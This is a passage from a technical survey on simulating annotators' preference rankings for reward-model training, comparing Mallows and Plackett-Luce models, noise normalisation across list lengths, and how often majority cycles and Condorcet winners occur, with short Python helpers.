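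In the basic model, annotators make no mistakes. To add noise, a researcher can set each annotator's reward for a response to the negative squared distance between the annotator's point and the response's point, then sample rankings from a Plackett-Luce model with those rewards. Annotators then disagree partly because of taste and partly because of error, and the model's temperature controls the amount of error.

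Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) used simulated annotators of this kind to test *PAL*, a method for training reward models on people with different tastes. They combined two to four basic tastes into a preferred point for each annotator in a 16-dimensional space, and each annotator always chose whichever of two items was nearer to that point. A reward model that allowed several tastes was 7% more accurate than one that assumed a single taste. But with too few comparisons per annotator, allowing several tastes could reduce accuracy.

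Language models represent text as lists of numbers, so a researcher could use real responses as the points. Chen and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that ordinary distance between these representations matches human judgements of similarity, so their method learns a transformation of the space. In a simulation, this problem doesn't arise because the researcher decides what distance means, but the simulated annotators' preferences may then depend on features that no real person would notice.

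### Mixtures of groups

A mixture model divides annotators into groups, each with its own Mallows or Plackett-Luce model. For each annotator, the program picks a group with probability equal to the group's share of the population, then samples a ranking from that group's model. The main parameters are the shares and each group's central order or rewards. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2020) uses the same noise parameter φ for every Mallows group, but groups can also differ in how noisy they are.

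If the program assigns each annotator to a group at random, a group with a 60% chance of being picked will usually get between 50 and 70 of 100 annotators. *Map of Elections* (2024) fixes the group sizes instead, generating a set share of voters' rankings around one order and the rest around its reverse. Fixed sizes are probably better for an experiment on how group size affects a result.

Mixtures can also fix the Plackett-Luce model's problem with near-duplicate responses. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by a reward gap of 5 and the other half prefer B by the same gap, so B comes first 50% of the time. Adding a copy of A to the list lowers this only to 49.5%, because the two copies mostly split the first places given by annotators who prefer A.

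### A divided group that looks like a careless one

In an example with three responses and φ = 0.5, the rankings of 60% of annotators scatter around A, B, C, and those of the other 40% scatter around the reverse, C, B, A. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a single Mallows model in which everyone shares the order A, B, C but makes many more mistakes, with φ = 0.875.

| Ranking | 60% group | 40% group | Everyone in the mixture | One shared order, φ = 0.875 |
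| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.048 | 0.248 | 0.202 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.152 | 0.177 |
| B, A, C | 0.190 | 0.095 | 0.152 | 0.177 |
| B, C, A | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.190 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.381 | 0.181 | 0.135 |

A beats B with probability 0.667 in the larger group and 0.333 in the smaller group. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.533, and B beats C with the same average probability. A beats C with probability 0.762 in the larger group and 0.238 in the smaller group, for a weighted average of 0.552.

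The single Mallows model gives probabilities of 0.533 for A over B, 0.533 for B over C and 0.555 for A over C. Telling that 0.555 from the divided annotators' 0.552 would take around 100,000 judgements of A against C. A reward model trained on the pairs would put A slightly above B and B slightly above C, as if the annotators agreed but were careless, even though 40% of them hold the opposite order.

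This Mallows model matches the mixture less closely for longer lists. With 16 responses, the mixture places the first response above the last in 60% of rankings, compared with 80% for the single model. But the pooled preferences still look like some kind of noise around one order. If p is the larger group's win rate for a pair, the pooled rate is 0.4 + 0.2p, which increases with p. The pooled pairs therefore satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, as each group's pairs do. A test of that condition would not detect the split.

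Whole rankings distinguish the mixture from the single model more clearly, because C, B, A is the second most common ranking in the mixture but the rarest in the single model. Mao and Wu discuss a more extreme case, in which two equal groups have opposite orders and there is no noise. Every pair is then split 50/50, as in impartial culture, but looking at each annotator's answers on two pairs together is enough to recover both groups' orders.

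Summary statistics can hide a split too. A common measure of agreement is the gap between the two sides' vote shares on each pair, averaged over all pairs. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that it is zero both for two equal, opposed camps and for a population that holds every ranking equally often. They propose a polarisation index based on how much closer the rankings are to the best two central orders than to the best single one. With eight responses, the index is 1 for the opposed camps and 0.23 for the uniform population.

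### Keeping track of who answered

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this limit in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Anonymous choices between two responses reveal the average preference for that pair, but not how much of the disagreement is lasting, which can be measured by asking the same annotators twice. In the mixture above, two different annotators disagree about A and C 49% of the time, while one annotator asked twice gives conflicting answers 36% of the time. If everyone shared one order with φ = 0.875, both figures would be 49%.

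The proof assumes that, given an annotator's taste, the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make lasting disagreement look larger than it is.

A simulation can avoid the ambiguity by keeping each annotator in the same group for every prompt and storing an annotator number with each label. Many setups discard this information. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, gives each annotator separate Bradley-Terry rewards and draws an annotator at random for each comparison, but doesn't pass the annotator's identity to the training algorithm.

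*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that without that information, even the population's average reward cannot be recovered. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by a reward gap of 1.5, and 40% prefer B by a gap of 3.7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the pooled labels split almost exactly 50/50, as they would if nobody had any preference. A reward model would therefore score A and B as equals, even though B's average reward is higher by 0.58.

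### What voting researchers use

Boehmer and colleagues surveyed how often researchers choose each model. They covered papers published between 2010 and 2023 at AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS, three large AI conferences, plus IJCAI papers from 2009. They searched the papers for words related to elections and experiments and checked the matches by hand. For each experiment, they recorded the source of the votes, the size of the elections and the number of samples.

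Of the 163 papers they kept, 130 used rankings, and the percentages below refer to those 130. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Model | What the researcher sets | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial culture | Nothing | 54.6% |
| Mallows, including mixtures | Central order and φ for each group | 28.5% |
| Euclidean | Number of dimensions and distribution of points | 20% |
| Urn | Contagion α | 15.3% |

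Twenty-one papers (16.2%) relied on impartial culture alone. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (Szufa, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the papers with rankings used a single source, although more recent papers tend to use more. The survey covers voting research, so it doesn't show what people who train reward models do.

Impartial culture is useful because it has no settings. Two papers that use it with the same numbers of responses and annotators sample from the same distribution, so readers can compare their results directly. Boehmer and colleagues largely accept it as a common yardstick for this reason. Some findings also hold under other models. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*, which studies cases where extra support for a candidate makes that candidate lose, first used impartial culture, then found the same main patterns with urn and Mallows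 models.

Impartial culture is a poor model of human annotators because it implies that they are as likely to prefer an incoherent answer to a correct one as the reverse. Any majority in the data arises by chance, and its share tends towards half as annotators are added. An aggregation rule that does badly on such data might still work well with annotators who agree on most pairs. The choice of model particularly affects majority cycles, and a later section covers how often they appear.

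Boehmer and colleagues suggest that researchers either cover as wide a range of elections as possible or, if they know what kind of real data they are simulating, choose models that produce similar data. They don't name a single best model, but for generally realistic data they recommend Mallows with the rescaled noise setting norm-φ, urns with small α, and Euclidean models with more dimensions, such as a five-dimensional cube. They base this advice partly on maps that compare synthetic and real elections, which a later section examines. They strongly encourage anyone who uses impartial culture to add other models. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) goes further than most papers, using eight families of preferences to both train and test voting rules.

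Urn rankings are fine for testing aggregation rules, but a reward model can't learn from them how to score a new response, because the popular orders have nothing to do with the text. Mixtures can tie rankings to the text if each group has its own gold reward model, and Euclidean models can if the points come from features of the responses. A mixture with exactly opposite orders is best kept as a stress test, because Szufa and colleagues found that real elections rarely come close to complete antagonism. Annotators who disagree about length or tone will also often agree that a wrong answer is worse than a right one.

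## Setting the noise when the number of responses changes

With the same Mallows dispersion φ, simulated annotators reverse a smaller share of the pairs in longer lists. At φ = 0.5, an annotator reverses about 27% of the pairs in a list of four responses but only 11% in a list of 16. Any method will therefore tend to look better on the longer lists, because their data is cleaner. A researcher who simulates one experiment with four responses per prompt and another with 16 will probably want equally careful annotators in both, and so needs a different φ for each.

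### Why a fixed φ makes long lists cleaner

The reversed share is the expected fraction of pairs that a sampled ranking orders differently from the true order. To calculate it, a researcher needs the expected swap distance. Diaconis and Ram, in *Analysis of systematic scan Metropolis algorithms using Iwahori-Hecke algebra techniques*, give a formula for a broad family of models that includes Mallows. For n responses it becomes

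E[d] = nφ/(1 − φ) − [1·φ/(1 − φ) + 2·φ²/(1 − φ²) + … + n·φⁿ/(1 − φⁿ)]

reversed share = E[d] / (n(n − 1)/2)

Repeated insertion makes the formula easier to follow. Each response enters the list at the bottom and may move up past some of the better ones. The i-th response passes φ/(1 − φ) − i·φⁱ/(1 − φⁱ) better responses on average. With φ = 0.5, the averages for the first four responses are 0, 0.33, 0.57 and 0.73, which add up to 1.64 reversed pairs out of six, or 27%.

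This average never exceeds φ/(1 − φ), which is 1 when φ = 0.5, however long the list gets. The number of reversed pairs therefore grows roughly as n, while the total number of pairs grows as n².

| Responses | Reversed pairs, φ = 0.5 | All pairs | Reversed share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6 | 27% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 45 | 16% |
| 16 | 13.3 | 120 | 11% |
| 100 | 97.3 | 4,950 | 2% |

For any fixed φ below 1, the reversed share falls to zero as the list grows. This matters even in an experiment with a single list length if φ was estimated from lists of a different length. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* fitted φ to rankings of five language models. If such a fit gave φ = 0.5, the annotators would reverse 25% of pairs. Using the same φ to simulate lists of 16 would reduce the reversed share by more than half.

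### The normalised dispersion

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2021), in *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*, proposed choosing the reversed share first and then finding the φ that produces it. They called the reversed share rel-φ. Later papers double it and call the result norm-φ:

norm-φ = 4 × E[d] / (n(n − 1))

Norm-φ runs from 0, where every ranking equals the central order, to 1, where rankings are uniformly random (impartial culture) and reverse half of all pairs on average. A norm-φ of 0.5 therefore means that annotators reverse 25% of pairs on average, whether they rank four responses or 400. Norm-φ is easy to confuse with rel-φ, which is half its value, so a rel-φ of 0.35 equals a norm-φ of 0.7.

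Nobody seems to have a simple formula for turning norm-φ back into φ. But the reversed share always rises with φ, so a program can find the right value by binary search. Suppose the target is 25% with ten responses:

1. Try φ = 0.5. The reversed share is 16.2%, which is too low, so the answer lies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Try the midpoint, 0.75. The share is 31.6%, which is too high.
3. Try 0.625. The share is 23.2%, which is too low.
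4. Try 0.6875. The share is 27.3%, which is too high.

Each step halves the remaining interval, and the search converges to φ = 0.653. The following code runs the same search for any list length. It adds up the average number of better responses that each response passes, which avoids dividing by zero when φ = 1.

```python
def reversed_share(phi, n):
    passed = 0
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
        weights = [phi**k for k in range(i)]
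        passed += sum(k * w for k, w in enumerate(weights)) / sum(weights)
    return passed / (n * (n - 1) / 2)

def find_phi(share, n):
    low, high = 0.0, 1.0
    for _ in range(50):
        mid = (low + high) / 2
        if reversed_share(mid, n) < share:
            low = mid
        else:
            high = mid
    return (low + high) / 2
```

For a reversed share of 25%, `find_phi` returns 0.458 for four responses and 0.746 for 16. The values below come from a conversion table in *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections*.

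| Reversed share | norm-φ | φ, n = 5 | φ, n = 10 | φ, n = 20 | φ, n = 50 | φ, n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.360 | 0.527 | 0.734 | 0.846 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.504 | 0.653 | 0.784 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.783 | 0.863 | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.982 |

With five responses, φ and norm-φ are nearly equal, which may be one reason the problem is easy to miss in small experiments. With 100 responses, almost all of the interesting values of φ are above 0.8. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy proved that for a fixed norm-φ, the gap between φ and 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a reversed share of 25%, φ is about 1 − 5.74/n in long lists. At n = 100 this gives 0.943, close to the exact value of 0.946.

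The table also shows that drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1, which is meant to cover all levels of noise, gives mostly low noise when there are many responses. The reversed share is below 10% in 22% of draws with five responses and in 85% of draws with 100. Most of an experiment with 100 responses therefore uses annotators who nearly agree. *Map of Elections* found the same pattern by plotting simulated elections according to their similarity. Elections with more candidates crowded towards perfect agreement when φ was uniform, but the plots looked about the same for every number of candidates when norm-φ was uniform.

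Evenly spaced values of φ, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, have the same problem. They are common in the voting experiments that Boehmer and colleagues surveyed, although researchers have tended to favour larger values, which partly offsets the problem.

### What stays constant under each setting

Some other properties of the rankings still change with the length of the list when the reversed share is held constant. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy checked which of several properties of Mallows rankings depend on length. The table applies their formulas to two cases, one with φ fixed at 0.5 and the other with norm-φ fixed at 0.5.

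| Property | φ = 0.5, n = 10 | φ = 0.5, n = 100 | norm-φ = 0.5, n = 10 | norm-φ = 0.5, n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed share | 16% | 2% | 25% | 25% |
| Best response comes first | 50% | 50% | 35% | 5% |
| Average position of best response | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | about 18 |
| Best response beats second best | 67% | 67% | 60% | 51% |
| Best response beats worst | 99% | nearly 100% | 94% | 98% |

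The best response comes first with probability (1 − φ)/(1 − φⁿ), which quickly approaches 1 − φ as n grows. With a fixed φ, its chance of coming first is therefore almost the same in a list of ten as in a list of 100, because the added responses rarely come first. With a fixed norm-φ, a longer list contains more responses that are nearly as good as the best one, so its chance of coming first falls toward zero as the list grows.

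With φ = 0.5, the best response ranks second on average in any long list. That is 11% of the way down a list of ten but only 1% of the way down a list of 100. With norm-φ = 0.5, its average position is 19% of the way down the list of ten and 17% of the way down the list of 100.

Adding responses doesn't change the probability that the third-best response beats the fifth-best if φ is fixed. But if norm-φ is fixed instead, φ rises with n, so the probability for every such pair moves closer to 50%.

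The difference between keeping norm-φ fixed and keeping φ fixed is clearer with more noise than in the table. With ten responses and norm-φ = 0.8 (φ = 0.863), the best response beats the worst 72% of the time. If the list grows to 100 responses and norm-φ stays at 0.8, this rises only to 77%. If φ stays at 0.863 instead, the best response beats the worst almost every time, because the worst is now 99 places below it instead of nine.

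Fixing the reversed share also makes it harder for a group of annotators to identify the best response as the list grows. In simulations with 100 rankings per profile, Boehmer and colleagues found that the true best response became less likely to get the most first places in longer lists if norm-φ was fixed. If φ was fixed, this chance stayed about the same. They found the same pattern for its chance of being the Condorcet winner, which the next section covers.

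### No property behaves well under both

These differences follow from a theorem in the same paper. A noise setting behaves well for a property if, in very long lists, different values of the setting still give different results, and those results cover the whole range between no noise and pure noise. It fails completely if all values strictly between 0 and 1 approach the same result as lists grow. The theorem covers any property that always moves in one direction as φ rises. If either φ or norm-φ behaves well for such a property, the other fails completely.

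The proof relies on the fact that, as lists get longer, a fixed norm-φ above 0 pushes φ towards 1. Beyond about 3,600 responses, for example, a list with φ = 0.9 is less noisy than one with norm-φ = 0.01. If a property increases with noise and behaves well under norm-φ, then in long enough lists any fixed φ below 1 gives it a lower value than any fixed positive norm-φ, however small. The property must therefore fall to its noise-free value for every fixed φ below 1. The same comparison in reverse proves the other half.

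No setting keeps everything constant when n changes, so a researcher has to choose between the two. For example, the chance that an annotator gets the entire ranking right goes to zero under both as n grows. With φ = 0.5, it is 38% for three responses and 0.3% for ten.

### Football, music and cycling

Whether real rankings behave more like a fixed φ or a fixed norm-φ is an empirical question. Boehmer and colleagues looked at three collections of complete rankings with widely varying lengths:

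- **American college football:** Media outlets rank the teams every week. Some rank only the top division, with 118 to 132 teams, and others rank two divisions together, with 239 to 258.
- **Spotify:** Each profile contains the daily top 200 songs in one country over a month, without the songs that were missing on any day.
- **Tour de France:** Each stage of a race ranks the cyclists, and only those who finished every stage count. In some years this leaves fewer than 20.

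Real data have no known central order, and finding the natural substitute, the order with the smallest total swap distance to the rankings, can take too long for lists of this size. Boehmer and colleagues instead recorded how often each item appeared in each position and measured how far the resulting table was from one produced by identical rankings. Their scale runs from 0, for complete agreement, to 1, for rankings that are as diverse as possible. In all three collections the measure stayed roughly constant as the lists got longer, as it does in simulated data with a fixed norm-φ. With a fixed φ, it would have fallen towards zero.

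In the Spotify data, the estimated Mallows parameter φ is about 0.6 for profiles with 50 to 60 songs and about 0.8 for profiles with 160 songs. The estimate is higher in the second group because the lists are longer, not because tastes change faster. The noise is almost the same in both groups, since φ = 0.6 with 55 songs implies a reversed share of 5.2% and φ = 0.8 with 160 songs implies 4.8%. A researcher who fitted φ to the shorter lists and used it to simulate rankings of 160 songs would get a reversed share of only 1.8%.

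In the football data, when the lists roughly doubled in length, the most popular first choice's share of first places fell from 59% to 49%, and it was the Condorcet winner in 72% of profiles instead of 91%. A fixed φ would have kept both figures about the same. The average position of the most popular first choice, as a fraction of the list, hardly changed, as a fixed norm-φ predicts. The extra teams probably caused the change, rather than different methods at the outlets with longer lists, because the figures went back up to 63% and 91% when Boehmer and colleagues removed the lower-division teams from those lists.

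This is decent evidence against using a fixed φ by default, but it comes from teams, songs and cyclists, mostly in lists much longer than anyone would ask an annotator to rank. The list lengths were also not random. A Spotify list is short when many songs dropped out of the top 200 during the month, so short lists may come from unusual months. None of the three collections shows whether people who rank 16 chatbot answers reverse the same share of pairs as people who rank four.

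### When a larger n also means less noise

Boehmer and colleagues use a 2014 experiment by Busa-Fekete and colleagues to show how a fixed φ can mislead. The experiment compared a new algorithm with an older method for recovering the central order from pairwise comparisons. With ten items and φ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the new algorithm did better at the lower noise levels. With 20 items and the same values of φ, its advantage was larger, and it also did better at some of the higher noise levels.

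The longer lists were less noisy. At φ = 0.7, the share of reversed pairs is 28% for ten items but only 18% for 20, and at φ = 0.5 it falls from 16% to 9%. The algorithm was already better on less noisy data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of noise. To keep the share of reversed pairs at 28%, the test with 20 items would have needed φ ≈ 0.82.

The same thing could happen with two methods whose relative performance doesn't depend on list length. Suppose method A beats method B whenever annotators reverse fewer than 20% of pairs. A then wins for φ below 0.57 with ten responses and below 0.72 with 20. A would appear to scale better on a chart with φ on the horizontal axis, but if the axis were norm-φ, the methods would cross at 0.4 for both list lengths.

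A fixed φ also distorts mixtures of groups. As the lists get longer, each group's rankings cluster more tightly around its own central order, so the groups become easier to tell apart even though the noise setting hasn't changed. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulates users with different tastes by drawing several central orders at random and giving every group the same φ. In a setup like this, a method for detecting groups would seem to benefit from longer lists.

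Comparing φ between surveys can also mislead when they have different numbers of items. Boehmer and colleagues imagine a company that asks people to rank five conventional advertisements and 25 provocative ones, then estimates φ = 0.5 for the first set and φ = 0.9 for the second. The company might conclude that opinions are far more divided on the provocative advertisements. The shares of reversed pairs are 25% and 35%, so opinions do differ more on the second set, but by much less than the two φ values suggest.

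### How Plackett-Luce rankings change with n

Plackett-Luce rankings need no conversion when the number of responses changes, because the chance that two responses swap places depends only on their own rewards and the temperature τ. The effect of adding responses depends on where their rewards come from.

Suppose the rewards are independent draws from one distribution. Every pair then consists of two random draws, however many others are in the list, so the reversed share is the average of

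1 / (1 + exp(|r(A) − r(B)|/τ))

over all possible pairs of draws. This average doesn't involve n. For rewards from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and τ = 1, it is about 27%, for four responses and for 400.

The best response's chance of first place still falls. The average Plackett-Luce weight of a standard normal reward is 1.65. Among ten responses, the highest reward is typically about 1.5, which gives it about a 30% chance of first place. Among 100 responses, the highest is about 2.5. Its weight is about 12 out of a total of roughly 165, so its chance is about 7%. The chance falls because the total weight grows faster than the highest weight. It goes to zero for any reward distribution with a finite average weight, including the normal distribution and any distribution with an upper limit.

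A Mallows model with the same reversed share of 27% gives similar figures, about 32% for ten responses and 5% for 100. In both models, the figure falls as the number of responses grows, and for the same reason.

Missing the best response matters less in a long list, because the second-best response is usually closer to it. But with standard normal rewards and τ = 1, the average true reward of the response a single annotator ranks first approaches 1 as n grows, while the highest reward available keeps rising. Having one noisy annotator choose from 1,000 responses instead of 100 therefore barely improves the average reward of the chosen response.

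Now suppose each new response is worse than all the earlier ones, with a gap of 1 between neighbours. If the best reward is 0, the others are −1, −2, −3 and so on. The best response comes first with probability

1 / (1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻² + … + e⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

This is 0.64 for four responses and settles at 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The share of reversed pairs falls from 18% for four responses to 9% for ten and 1% for 100, since most pairs in a long list are far apart. Plackett-Luce therefore behaves like Mallows with a fixed norm-φ when rewards are independent, and like Mallows with a fixed φ when rewards fall by equal steps.

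Rescaling each prompt's rewards so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1, a common preprocessing step, can undo this because it makes the typical gap between responses depend on n. The range of four standard normal rewards averages about 2.1, and the range of 16 averages about 3.5. After rescaling, two typical responses in the longer list are about 58% as far apart as in the shorter one, so the same temperature produces noisier rankings. Dividing all rewards in the dataset by the same constant avoids this problem.

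### Which setting suits language model responses

When a developer samples more responses to a prompt from the same language model with the same settings, the sixteenth response is as likely as the first to be the best. New responses can therefore land anywhere in the ranking, and the gaps between neighbouring responses shrink. Either a fixed norm-φ or Plackett-Luce with gold rewards and a constant temperature fits this case.

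Boehmer and colleagues tested a version of this idea by sampling profiles of 100 rankings of 200 items, deleting items at random and comparing the results with profiles generated directly at the shorter length. The two kinds of profile were nearly identical on every property they checked, such as the most popular item's share of first places, when norm-φ was fixed, but differed greatly when φ was fixed. Random deletion does not change the reversed share on average in any model, because the remaining pairs are a random selection of the original pairs.

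A fixed φ makes sense when longer lists add progressively worse items. Boehmer and colleagues give the example of websites that list the best smartphones, where a top 20 presumably adds ten phones that are worse than those in the top ten. Something similar happens if a developer sorts responses with a reward model and shows annotators the top four, then the top eight. It could also happen if a developer starts with an answer from the strongest available model and adds answers from weaker and weaker ones. If the added responses are all equally bad, neither setting works well, and it's better to give those responses low rewards in a Plackett-Luce model.

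Neither setting accounts for tired annotators. Ranking 16 long answers is much harder than ranking four, so people may well reverse a larger share of pairs. A researcher who wants to model this effect has to raise norm-φ or the temperature as n grows, ideally based on a small study with real annotators.

### Choosing and reporting the noise

The following procedure works for most experiments in which n varies:

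1. **Decide what a new response is.** Use a fixed norm-φ if it could land anywhere in the order and a fixed φ if it belongs at the bottom. With Plackett-Luce, draw or measure the new rewards accordingly.
2. **Choose several reversed shares.** Values of 10%, 25% and 40% cover a wide range. If the experiment should resemble one group of annotators, estimate the share from their rankings.
3. **Convert the shares.** For Mallows, compute a separate φ for each n. For Plackett-Luce, average the formula above over pairs of scored responses and search for the temperature that gives the right share. If the rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation s, temperatures of 0.5s, s and 2s give about 17%, 27% and 37%. Keep the chosen temperature for every n.
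4. **Check the sample.** Count the reversed pairs in the generated rankings. Diaconis and Ram also give the variance of the swap distance, which for ten responses and φ = 0.5 implies a standard deviation of 3.4 pairs. The average over 1,000 rankings should therefore be within about half a percentage point of 16.2%. A larger error suggests a mistake in the formula or the central order.
5. **Report more than one number.** Give n, φ and the reversed share, along with the best response's chance of first place. For Plackett-Luce, give the temperature and the distribution of rewards.
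6. **Repeat the main result under the other setting.** If a method's advantage grows with n under both, the noise setting is unlikely to explain it.

Step 5 needs care because papers use different notation for the normalised setting. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) writes it as norm-φ and defines it in terms of the expected swap distance, so a reader can reproduce the data. *Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (2026) also uses the normalised model but writes the setting as φ. With the eight candidates in that paper's experiments, a value of 0.5 means a reversed share of 25%. Someone who entered 0.5 into a classic Mallows sampler would get 19%.

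For step 6, the two runs should have the same level of noise at one chosen list length. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (2025) tests its selection rules on both classic and normalised Mallows data because its experiments involve different numbers of candidates. It sets the parameter the same way for both models. But φ = 0.5 and norm-φ = 0.5 produce different amounts of noise with ten candidates, so a difference between such runs could come from the starting level of noise instead of the effect of n. A researcher could match the models at ten responses, with φ = 0.653 and norm-φ = 0.5, then keep those values fixed as the number of responses changes.

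## Estimating how often majority cycles appear as responses are added

The reversed share describes one annotator's mistakes. When several annotators rank the same responses, an experiment also depends on their majorities, and longer lists are more likely to contain a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) proves how quickly this risk grows under two models of annotators. The theorems are useful to anyone simulating annotators, but they don't support the paper's broad conclusion that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

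### Scores exist unless majorities cycle

Liu and colleagues require only that a reward model give the higher score to whichever of two responses most annotators prefer. The size of the gap between scores doesn't matter, so if no scores meet this requirement, no reward model can, whether or not it uses the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that, if no pair is tied, suitable scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

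As explained earlier, no scores can match the majority preferences if those preferences contain a cycle. If there is no cycle, we can construct such scores. We start at any response and repeatedly move to one that a majority prefers to the current one. We can never return to an earlier response, since that would complete a cycle, so we must end at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

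Only cycles of three need checking, because any longer cycle means that a cycle of three also exists. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and ends with some response Z beating A. If B beats Z, then A, B and Z form a cycle of three. If Z beats B, leaving out A gives a shorter cycle, and the same step can be repeated until a cycle of three is found.

This makes cycles easy to count in simulated data. In any three responses without a cycle, exactly one beats the other two. If wᵢ is the number of other responses that the i-th response beats by majority, then

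cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − [w₁(w₁ − 1)/2 + … + wₙ(wₙ − 1)/2]

The following code applies the formula to a list of rankings from an odd number of annotators:

```python
from math import comb

def cyclic_triples(rankings):
    n, m = len(rankings[0]), len(rankings)
    place = [{item: i for i, item in enumerate(r)} for r in rankings]
    wins = [sum(sum(p[a] < p[b] for p in place) > m / 2
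                for b in range(n) if b != a) for a in range(n)]
    return comb(n, 3) - sum(comb(w, 2) for w in wins)
```

Even when suitable scores exist, training may not produce them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. There is no cycle, and C is the Condorcet winner. When annotators compare every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by total wins, and A has seven wins to C's six. The fitted model therefore scores A highest, although most annotators rank C first.

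### The smallest case

Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, all equally likely under impartial culture. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, at least two annotators must agree with each of these three preferences, which makes at least six agreements in total. One ranking can agree with at most two of the preferences, so every annotator must agree with exactly two. The cycle therefore occurs only when one annotator ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. There are six ways to assign these rankings to the annotators and six more for the opposite cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

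With five annotators it is 6.9%, and with unlimited annotators it approaches 8.8%. If the three majorities were independent coin flips, the chance would be 25%. They aren't independent, because an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues calculate the covariances between these votes, which imply a correlation of −1/3. With many annotators the vote margins are approximately normal, and the chance of a cycle becomes

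2 × [1/8 − 3 × arcsin(1/3)/(4π)] = 0.088

An even number of annotators complicates matters because pairs can tie, which an odd number avoids. With four annotators, a strict cycle of three responses is impossible. Each of its three pairwise preferences would need at least three supporters, or nine in total, but each ranking can support only two of the three preferences, so four rankings supply at most eight. A cycle of four responses is still possible. If the annotators report the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1, while A ties with C and B ties with D.

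Another model besides impartial culture gives a figure of this size. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of annotators holding each of the six rankings at random, with every division equally likely, and about 6% of the draws contained a cycle. This model is the same as an urn model with α = 1/6 and unlimited annotators.

### Why long lists almost always contain a cycle

For impartial culture with at least three annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that

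P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither n nor m. The proof divides the list into separate groups of three. The order of one group reveals nothing about the order of another, so each group is an independent chance for a cycle. With three annotators, a group has no cycle with probability 17/18, and the chance that all the groups avoid one is (17/18)^(n/3) when n is a multiple of three.

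By this argument, the probability of a cycle is at least 25% for 16 responses and 85% for 100. The true probabilities are higher, since a cycle can also involve responses from different groups. With three annotators, four responses have a 17% chance of containing a cycle. Sixteen responses form 560 triples, of which about 31 are cyclic on average.

The second theorem covers the Luce model, which uses the Plackett-Luce ranking formula given earlier. The same exponential bound holds if every weight stays between two fixed positive limits as n grows, but its constants depend on those limits and on the number of annotators, and can be tiny. With three annotators and all rewards within a range of 1, the bound in the proof reaches 50% only at about 180,000 responses.

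Direct calculation gives a 1.1% chance of a cycle when three Plackett-Luce annotators rank responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, about a fifth of the chance under impartial culture. In a long list with a reward gap of 1 between neighbours, every group of three neighbours has this chance. A list of 186 responses contains 62 separate groups, so a cycle is more likely than not by that length at the latest. The theorem doesn't cover these rewards because they have no lower limit, but the argument about separate groups still applies.

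### The chance of a Condorcet winner

If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. But a cycle can also occur among lower-ranked responses while one response beats all the others, so the absence of a Condorcet winner is a more serious failure of agreement than a cycle alone.

Under the same conditions on the weights, Liu and colleagues show that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls in proportion to

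n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, for a fixed number of annotators m of at least three. The symbol ⌈m/2⌉ means m/2 rounded up. For three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so four times as many responses roughly halve the chance. For five annotators, four times as many responses reduce it to about 40% of its earlier value, and for any even number to about 25%. Even numbers do worse because a tie doesn't count as a win.

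A rough calculation explains the exponent for three annotators:

1. A is the Condorcet winner if no other response is above it in two or more of the three rankings.
2. Suppose every annotator places A within the top fraction x of the list. Any other response then has a chance of about x² of being above A for two given annotators.
3. There are about n other responses, so A is likely to beat them all only if x² is around 1/n or less. That makes x about 1/√n.
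4. All three annotators place A this high with probability of about x³, or n^(−3/2).
5. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the total chance is about n × n^(−3/2) = n^(−1/2).

Bounded weights change each of these probabilities by at most a constant factor, so the exponent is the same for Plackett-Luce as for impartial culture.

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) had already shown, for impartial culture with an odd number of annotators, exactly how fast the chance of a Condorcet winner falls as responses are added. With three annotators and n responses, the chance approaches 2.78/√n. The paper also disproved a claim that impartial culture makes a Condorcet winner least likely. The chance is lowest with rotated orders, where the responses are arranged in a circle and each annotator ranks them in order around it from a random starting point. The table gives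 the chance of a Condorcet winner for three annotators under both models.

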